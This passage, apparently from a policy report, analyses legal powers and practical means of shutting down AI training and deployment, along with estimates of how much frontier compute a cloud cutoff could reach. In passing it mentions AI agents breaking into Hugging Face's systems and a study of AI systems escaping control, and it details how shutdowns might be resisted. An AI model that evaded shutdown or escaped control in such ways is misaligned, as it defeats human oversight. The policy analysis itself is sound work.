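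The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models. It kept foreign employees away from the two models for two weeks or more, which may have slowed research, but American staff could continue working. A broader letter could perhaps bar foreign researchers from a whole training project. Even then, export controls couldn't stop a US company from training a model in the United States with American staff and using it only there.

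### What a president can order without Congress

The main limit on presidential orders to private companies comes from a 1952 dispute over steel. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. No statute authorized this. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and rejected the idea.

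In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Truman had to return the steel mills he had seized. The majority held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that command of the armed forces didn't extend to seizing factories at home. Justice Robert Jackson added a framework that courts still use. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

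A president who ordered Meta to stop training at its Ohio cluster without relying on a statute would have uncertain legal authority at best. The government would need a statute that authorizes the order, which is why it used export law against Anthropic and why the scope of each emergency law matters so much.

The steel case also shows that an unlawful order can stay in effect for a while. Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, but an appeals court let the seizure continue until the Supreme Court decided the case. An eight-week halt would hurt a developer in the middle of a training run, even if the developer eventually won in court.

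### Emergency powers over production, trade, electricity and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for that purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

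That would have forced Anthropic to do more work, which is the Act's purpose. A government that wanted to halt a training run could try to place an order large enough to fill the whole cluster. But if it had no real use for that much computing, a court might well see the order as a pretext. The Act's main powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader but applies mainly to foreign dealings. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It could bar a US developer from serving foreign customers or buying foreign equipment. It might also cite a foreign lender's or investor's interest to justify freezing the cluster itself, but doing this to a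 company that Americans own and run would stretch the law considerably.

The Act also exempts the exchange of information such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too.

Officials have no clear emergency power to cut off one data center's electricity. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order utilities and power plants to generate and deliver electricity in a shortage, and issue other orders after an attack on the grid, but these powers are meant to maintain the electricity supply. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to cut demand when the grid is in danger of failing, but a dangerous AI model wouldn't count as a grid emergency.

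*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if an AI system escaped its developer's control on identifiable hardware. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power quickly. Even if they could, the data center might keep running on backup generators, as some did when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Losing the grid might have little effect on an owner that generates its own power, as SpaceX does in Southaven.

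The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. If this power covers the fiber lines into a data center, the president could cut off the center's customers but not stop AI training there.

### Permits, courts and state laws

Environmental law can stop a cluster that depends on polluting generators. The Environmental Protection Agency can sue for an immediate halt when pollution poses an imminent danger, or issue its own order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit would take too long. Regulators and private groups can also sue over missing permits, as the NAACP did in Southaven. These actions could stop both training and deployment, but only while the site lacks another source of power, and they would not work against a developer with clean generators. The Texas approval pause is also limited, because it delays new grid connections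 but does not affect clusters already running.

Courts have the most flexible power. A judge can order a company to stop training a model, stop serving it, or both, whoever owns the machines. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, though it normally expires after 14 days. For a permanent injunction, the plaintiff must show that

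- it has suffered harm that can't be undone,
- money wouldn't be an adequate remedy,
- the balance of hardships favors an injunction, and
- an injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

But the plaintiff must also show that the developer has broken a law or is about to. Evidence that a training run is dangerous may not be enough if no law forbids it. A state could argue that an AI system attacking computers within its borders is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to force a shutdown if the company won't act voluntarily. That seems right for a system that is already causing damage, but a judge would find it much harder to stop a system because officials fear it will cause damage later.

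The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't create a power to shut down a model. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

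The table compares these powers at a US site that a developer owns. The speeds are estimates, except for the export letter.

| Power | Who decides, and on what finding | Speed | Could it stop training? | Could it stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department; risk to national security | Hours | Only work by foreign staff | Yes for foreigners, and for everyone if the developer can't tell them apart |
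| Defense Production Act | President; need for national defense | Days to weeks | Only by filling the cluster with government work | Only by filling the cluster with government work |
| Emergency Economic Powers Act | President; emergency with a foreign source | Days | Doubtful without a foreign interest | Foreign customers only |
| Emergency electricity orders | Energy secretary; power shortage or attack on the grid | Hours | Doubtful | Doubtful |
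| Communications Act | President; war or threat of war | Hours | No | Yes, if it covers the site's data lines |
| Environmental law | Regulators and courts; dangerous pollution or a missing permit | Days to months | Yes, if the site needs those generators | Yes, if the site needs those generators |
| Court injunction | Judge; violation of some law | Hours to months | Yes | Yes |
| State frontier-AI laws | State attorney general; missing plan or report | Months | No | No |

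### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Defense Department used different laws against Anthropic in early 2026, with much less effect on its operations. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, which let the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate its systems.

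A designation restricts what the government and its contractors can use in government work. It doesn't stop the supplier from training models or selling them to anyone else. Anthropic remained free to run its clusters throughout, and the government discussed using Mythos while defending the designation in court.

Hegseth initially went much further, announcing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so literal enforcement would have forced them to end Anthropic's cloud access. A developer with its own cluster would have kept its machines, though it might have struggled to buy parts and new chips.

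On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government. She found the designation under one of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, unlawful because that law applies only to an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider boycott, that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond first. A preliminary injunction had already suspended the measures for over five months.

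In one of its claims, Anthropic relied on the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Presidents evidently have more freedom over what the government buys than over what companies do with their own property.

The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. Under that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The majority concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change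 Claude's design to block authorized work (AP's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

National Law Review warns that, on that reading, the government could exclude an online software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The same reasoning would seem to cover every cloud provider. Contractors therefore face uncertainty, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create that uncertainty. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

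Losing government work would still cost Anthropic money. The company told the California court that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars if all the measures returned. But it took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so that loss wouldn't stop it from training models.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2 billion.

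As in the Fable case, it doesn't matter where the servers are or who owns them, because the power depends on whether the model is offered in Europe. The Commission could therefore withdraw a model from European users even if it runs on Meta's own machines in Ohio, but it couldn't stop Meta from training there or serving Americans. The process is also slower than a private letter, because the Commission would normally investigate and talk to the provider before acting.

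In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, provided the need is urgent and existing law isn't enough. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition or destroy property, so they could stop both AI training and deployment at a private site. They lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and they expire after 30 days even if approved, though ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a court would have little precedent for applying them to AI.

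The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, comes closer to an AI shutdown power. As introduced, it would regulate large data centers, including sites of 10 megawatts or more that a company runs for itself. Ministers could give the operators binding directions to protect national security. However, the bill covers threats to computer networks, so a minister would have to argue that a dangerous model is such a threat.

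China's regulators can find a legal basis more easily. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI let them order a provider to suspend a public service, and companies rarely challenge such orders in court. For private computing sites, the best precedent is China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining. On 18 June 2021, officials in Sichuan province told power companies to find and cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. Together with closures in other provinces, this helped cut the worldwide Bitcoin network's computing power by about half within weeks.

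The campaign wasn't completely successful. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China had about a fifth of the world's mining again by early 2022, apparently because many miners were operating in secret. A frontier training cluster would be harder to hide than miners, who can work in small, scattered groups.

### Proposals for a US shutdown power

Congress considered several explicit powers in 2026, mostly after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None had become law by late November.

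| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Covered systems, after a serious incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer itself | Its own system |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A company's AI development, on "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Sanders and Casar bills | Congress, by statute | All systems above a computing threshold |

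The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and a federal department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day.

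The bill calculates training costs at cloud prices, so an owner can't avoid coverage by citing its own cheaper machines. But its terms leave some large gaps. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, so a developer could train a dangerous model on its own cluster and keep it for internal use. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The fine may also be too small, since Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter.

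The FRONTIER Act goes further because it would cover development as well as released products. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that companies defying a suspension could face civil or criminal penalties. A commerce secretary could presumably use the act to stop a training run at a private site before the model's release.

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all systems that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train until the government had a review process, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The penalty could reach 20 years in prison. OpenAI passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 with GPT-4, and a cluster of 16,000 H100s could do so in less than three weeks. The bills would therefore cover many smaller owners as well as the frontier developers.

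Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the company decide whether to use its kill switch. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that a broad requirement would affect AI throughout the economy, including software that checks drug prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

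Supporters of government powers have good reason to worry about delay. An out-of-control system could do a lot of harm while lawyers debated whether an export law applied, and its developer might hesitate to stop a product earning millions of dollars an hour. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. It argues that the Fable order met none of these standards.

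The main argument against such powers is that officials could use them to punish companies they dislike. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that the appeals court ruling would allow any administration "to punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision before his department completed the required review. If officials could misuse a procurement law this way, they could do much more damage with a power to shut down every cluster a company owns. Secrecy makes abuse easier, and Just Security criticizes one-off private orders for leaving the public unable to tell why the government singled out one company.

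The two Anthropic rulings also disagree on when a company is entitled to a hearing. Lin found no urgency that justified acting before a hearing, while the appeals court accepted a later hearing because the government had a legitimate need to move quickly. A shutdown law could combine the two approaches by allowing an immediate order that expires within a few days unless a judge confirms it. If the government was wrong, the developer would lose some training time but wouldn't have to wait eight weeks for a ruling, as the steel companies did. Judges would need technical advisers to decide that quickly.

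Colgan and colleagues criticize the current proposals for a different reason. They think lawmakers have focused on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how to stop it.

### Enforcing an order on an owner who resists

Most companies would obey an order to halt. Their executives could go to prison, their money is in banks that follow court orders, and their staff wouldn't want to break the law for them. A company that resisted would more likely sue than lock officials out. In the procurement dispute, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within about a month.

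If an owner refused an order to halt work, the government would first have to find out which company controlled the cluster and where it was. That should be easy for a site as large as Colossus, which is visible in satellite images, but harder for a model spread over many small sites. Officials would then ask a federal judge to enforce the order. If the company ignored the judge too, the court could impose fines that rise each day, jail executives for contempt and send US marshals to the site.

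The marshals would need technicians, preferably from the company's own staff. The cleanest method is to stop the jobs through the scheduler and then turn off the servers. If nobody would provide the passwords, the technicians would have to cut the power. Backup generators start automatically when the grid fails, so the technicians would have to disable those first, then disconnect the batteries and the grid. At a site with its own gas turbines, they would also need to shut the fuel valves. If Colossus 2's 1,377 battery units each store about 3.9 megawatt-hours, the batteries alone could power the 1.4 gigawatts of computers there for more than three hours.

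Cutting power to SpaceX's clusters would stop three other developers' work as well as Grok, and a court would hesitate to disrupt four companies because of one model. It could instead order SpaceX to stop only the Grok jobs, but inspectors would then have to check the site's records, or rely on its staff, to confirm that the company had obeyed.

After the shutdown, officials would have to keep the site off and look for copies of the model. Even a model with 2 trillion parameters can fit on a single portable drive. The owner couldn't easily continue a large training run elsewhere, but it could run the finished model on a few rented or second-hand servers. To prevent that, the order would have to cover the model and everyone who held a copy. If a copy was abroad, the United States would need another government's help.

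## How many frontier developers a cloud cutoff can still reach

A cloud cutoff could largely stop two of the five US developers with the most computing, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly everything they use. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's main AI division) and SpaceXAI (the former xAI), mostly run on machines that their parent companies own. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 48% of the five developers' combined computing.

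### Epoch AI's estimates

The 48% comes from figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover research, training and serving finished models. The table gives them in H100e, and most of the 2024 figures come from the accompanying documentation.

| Developer | Who owns most of its machines | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
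| OpenAI | Cloud providers | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Cloud providers | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Total | | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | |

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into H100e and checked the result against the company's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion, which gave almost the same figure, 1.64 million H100e.

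Anthropic hasn't published a comparable power figure. Epoch AI started from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and allowed for extra error because the number came from a competitor. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large as OpenAI's, which would suggest a smaller fleet. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it probably paid less for its chips.

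Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's computing by multiplying the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned by the share that was probably running (69%) and the share of those that DeepMind probably used (46%). The last figure is the weakest because Google doesn't disclose DeepMind's share. The estimate for Meta uses a similar method and relies on a guess that its AI division used about half of the company's running chips. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its computing was at two sites that Epoch AI tracks closely. The documentation gives 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI instead of 615,000, which hardly affects the total.

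The two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, together used 2,933,000 H100e, or 48% of the 6,127,000 total. If the other estimates were right, the renters' share would be 41% with DeepMind at the top of its range and 53% with DeepMind at the bottom. The share could be as low as 30% or as high as 64%, but only if all five true values were at whichever end of their ranges moved the share furthest. If the five errors are independent, the 90% range for the share is roughly 39% to 56%.

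The 48% also leaves out some rented machines. Epoch AI's median estimates are 91,000 H100e of cloud capacity for Meta and 61,000 for SpaceXAI outside its two main sites, much of which was probably rented. Adding both would bring the reachable share to 50%. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on machines that Epoch AI doesn't count as OpenAI's. Including these could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter and the share by another three percentage points.

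### Whether ownership is rising

A cloud cutoff could probably reach a larger share of frontier developers' computing in 2025 than in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had 41% of the five developers' total at the end of 2024, and their share rose in 2025 because their combined computing grew almost fivefold while that of the three owner-operators grew 3.7 times. Measurement error could explain part of the increase. Epoch AI's alternative estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which uses cloud spending instead of power, would make the earlier share 45%, but neither estimate shows the owner-operators gaining share.

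Ownership of the world's AI chips became more concentrated, mostly among companies that rent them out. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25% and Meta roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Those three supply OpenAI and Anthropic, and none has an AI division as advanced as Google DeepMind. The concentration may have peaked since then, because Nvidia's sales in 2026 shifted from hyperscalers to neoclouds and other buyers.

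Epoch AI's changelog lists only the first release of its estimates, on 3 September 2026, so December 2025 is still the latest date with comparable figures. Other evidence suggests that the renters kept growing quickly. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

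Very little of this money is spent on buying machines. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $482 million would buy about 13 megawatts of clusters, or 1% of the capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

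Anthropic is reportedly struggling to get enough capacity from cloud companies (RTTNews, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars*, 2026). Leasing buildings and chips directly could also save it money. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that Anthropic could lease powered shells for about $2 million a year per megawatt, compared with about $16 million in its recent deals with neoclouds. The lower price covers only the building. Leasing TPUs at the price of Anthropic's first chip vehicle would add about $7 million before interest, and Anthropic would also have to pay for electricity and staff. The total would still be well below $16 million, though the neocloud price is for a different chip, Nvidia's Rubin.

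The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in about nine months and published the first test results in August. In those tests, which SemiAnalysis verified, the chip did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Jalapeño runs trained models, so it could help OpenAI serve its customers without Nvidia. OpenAI would still need other chips for training and buildings where no cloud provider controls the machines.

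Frontier developers as a group were therefore not becoming owners in 2025, and probably not in the first half of 2026 either. Anthropic is starting to lease chips and buildings directly, which could weaken cloud companies' control without making Anthropic an owner. Ownership statistics may lag behind such changes because Epoch AI (2026) counts every TPU as Google's, though it plans to revisit this method once Broadcom sells TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

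### Two scenarios for 2027

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic use a share r of the five developers' computing and move a share m of their own fleets to chips that no cloud provider controls. Suppose also that the three owner-operators lease a share L of their computing to rivals. A cutoff by every provider could then reach

reachable share = r(1 − m) + L(1 − r)

The value of r in 2027 depends on how fast each company's computing grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will roughly quadruple their computing in 2026, while the world's total roughly triples. If they quadruple it again in 2027, and the three owner-operators triple theirs in both years, r will rise from 48% to 62%. The table shows the reachable share for both values of r.

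| Change by the end of 2027 | All five grow equally | The renters grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 62% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic move a quarter of their fleets | 36% | 47% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic move half | 24% | 31% |
| Owner-operators lease out a fifth | 58% | 70% |
| A quarter moved and a fifth leased out | 46% | 54% |

If the renters grow faster, they would have to move almost a quarter of their computing just to keep the reachable share where it was in 2025. For Anthropic, a quarter is probably close to the maximum. Forlini reports that Anthropic's direct leases come to $125.2 billion over five years, which would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts of TPUs at the price of the first chip vehicle. Tom's Hardware reports a similar figure, 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that Anthropic will get through Broadcom from 2027. Outside forecasts in Epoch AI's article put Anthropic's total at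 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the total grew to 2.5 times that in 2027, the direct leases would cover about a quarter of it, even if all the chips arrived that year.

A cutoff might still reach these machines. Anthropic's partners will manage the data centers, so a partner with administrator access could shut Anthropic out just as a cloud company can. The 3.5 gigawatts also depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success, so Anthropic could lose some of this capacity if a cutoff elsewhere reduced its revenue.

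But moving a quarter of its computing could protect Anthropic more than the table suggests. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic moved that work first, a cloud cutoff would stop most of its training but leave most of its revenue, which it could use to rent or build a replacement. OpenAI would have to move more for the same protection, because it used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers.

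The leasing scenario has partly happened. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google cover about 800,000 H100e, not counting Anthropic's October expansion. That is about two-fifths of what Epoch AI expects SpaceX to have at its two Memphis-area sites in early 2027. But SpaceXAI had less than a fifth of the three owner-operators' computing in 2025. For the whole group to lease out a fifth, Google and Meta would have to lease out about 15% of their AI divisions' computing. Meta may start selling some capacity, but it seems unlikely to lease out that much by 2027, because it pays other providers for capacity beyond what it can build.

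### What one provider can stop

All these shares assume that every provider acts at once, and a provider acting alone can stop much less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips at the end of 2025, or 42% to 59% of its fleet. Amazon could therefore have stopped about half of Anthropic's computing and roughly a tenth of the five developers' combined total. The disruption would have been severe, but Anthropic could have moved its most important work to Google's machines.

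Most other providers matter less to any one developer. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI accounted for about 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $400 million, or roughly 3% of OpenAI's planned computing spending for an average quarter that year. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and Oracle and has signed contracts with Amazon and Google.

Even a limited cutoff can be expensive. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move out of SpaceX's data centers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including spare capacity and adapting its systems. Anthropic earns that much in two to four weeks at its third-quarter pace. The cost would be higher today because the estimate predates the October expansion of the SpaceX contract, but Anthropic would survive it if it could find replacement machines.

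Cutting off a developer that uses several cloud providers takes coordination. If a developer had five providers and each had an 80% chance of joining a voluntary boycott, all five would join only about a third of the time, assuming they decided independently. Any provider that refused could take over some of the others' business, which makes a complete boycott even less likely. A government order would largely solve the coordination problem because it would bind all five at once.

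Coordination wouldn't help a cutoff reach DeepMind. Counting DeepMind as a Google Cloud customer would raise the reachable share from 48% to 74%, but that would treat Google's internal budgeting as a provider's power over a client.

### Developers outside the five

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only the largest US developers. Leaving out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek matters more than their computing power would suggest, because they can be competitive with far less of it.

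Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about a million H100 equivalents, less than Anthropic alone was using. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, at least by rated speed. The 5% doesn't include smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to come close to the US hyperscalers.

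A cutoff by American providers can reach the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but not the machines they own in China. The 5% figure also leaves out this rented computing, which the November 2026 export rule targets. The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably if they do much of their training abroad, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much they rent there. China's own government could presumably order domestic cloud companies to stop serving a customer.

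The five US developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, published models that anyone can run, and other uses such as image generation, biology and advertising. Many small firms rent from a single provider, so they are the easiest customers to cut off. They are also often the quickest to recover, because a startup that needs 64 GPUs can look for them at dozens of neoclouds, while a company that needs a million has only a few possible suppliers. A rule that covered only the hyperscalers would therefore leave small customers plenty of alternatives, but extending it to every provider could stop most of them, except those that run published models on their own servers.

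### Whether enforcement through providers covers enough

Heim and colleagues support enforcement through providers largely because computing is so concentrated. The figures support this argument better now than in early 2024, because the five hyperscalers' share has risen by eight percentage points.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that a cutoff can reach, may also matter more than their 48% suggests. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind both at programming tasks that AI does largely on its own. According to The Signal, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in August that the two companies are on course to control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028. In a slower illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world total and reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they still rent most of their computing by then, providers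 could stop much more of the world's AI work than today.

Heim and colleagues concede that cluster owners would have to police themselves. The Center for a New American Security's on-chip licences and Representative Ted Lieu's bill would avoid this problem, because neither relies on cloud providers.

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker raised a different objection in 2024, when she worked at the AI company Cohere. She argued that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its risk, partly because smaller models often outperform larger ones. She was criticizing rules that apply above a computing threshold, but her objection also applies to enforcement through cloud providers. If a dangerous model can run on a few servers, a regulator that watches only the largest customers will miss it.

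Providers also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this to compete with it, according to Forlini. Requiring providers to verify what their customers do would give them more of this information. The three also invest in Anthropic, so they might be slow to report or stop work that raises the value of their shares. A regulator could reduce both problems by sending sensitive records to an independent inspector instead of the provider's own staff.

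About half of the five developers' computing is beyond any cloud provider's control, so the objection about owners is partly right. But that half belongs to just three companies, Google, Meta and SpaceX, all with large, easily identified sites in the United States. A government that already regulated the cloud providers could add direct rules for these three without tracking down thousands of owners. The harder part would be getting Congress to pass a law that covers training on a company's own machines.
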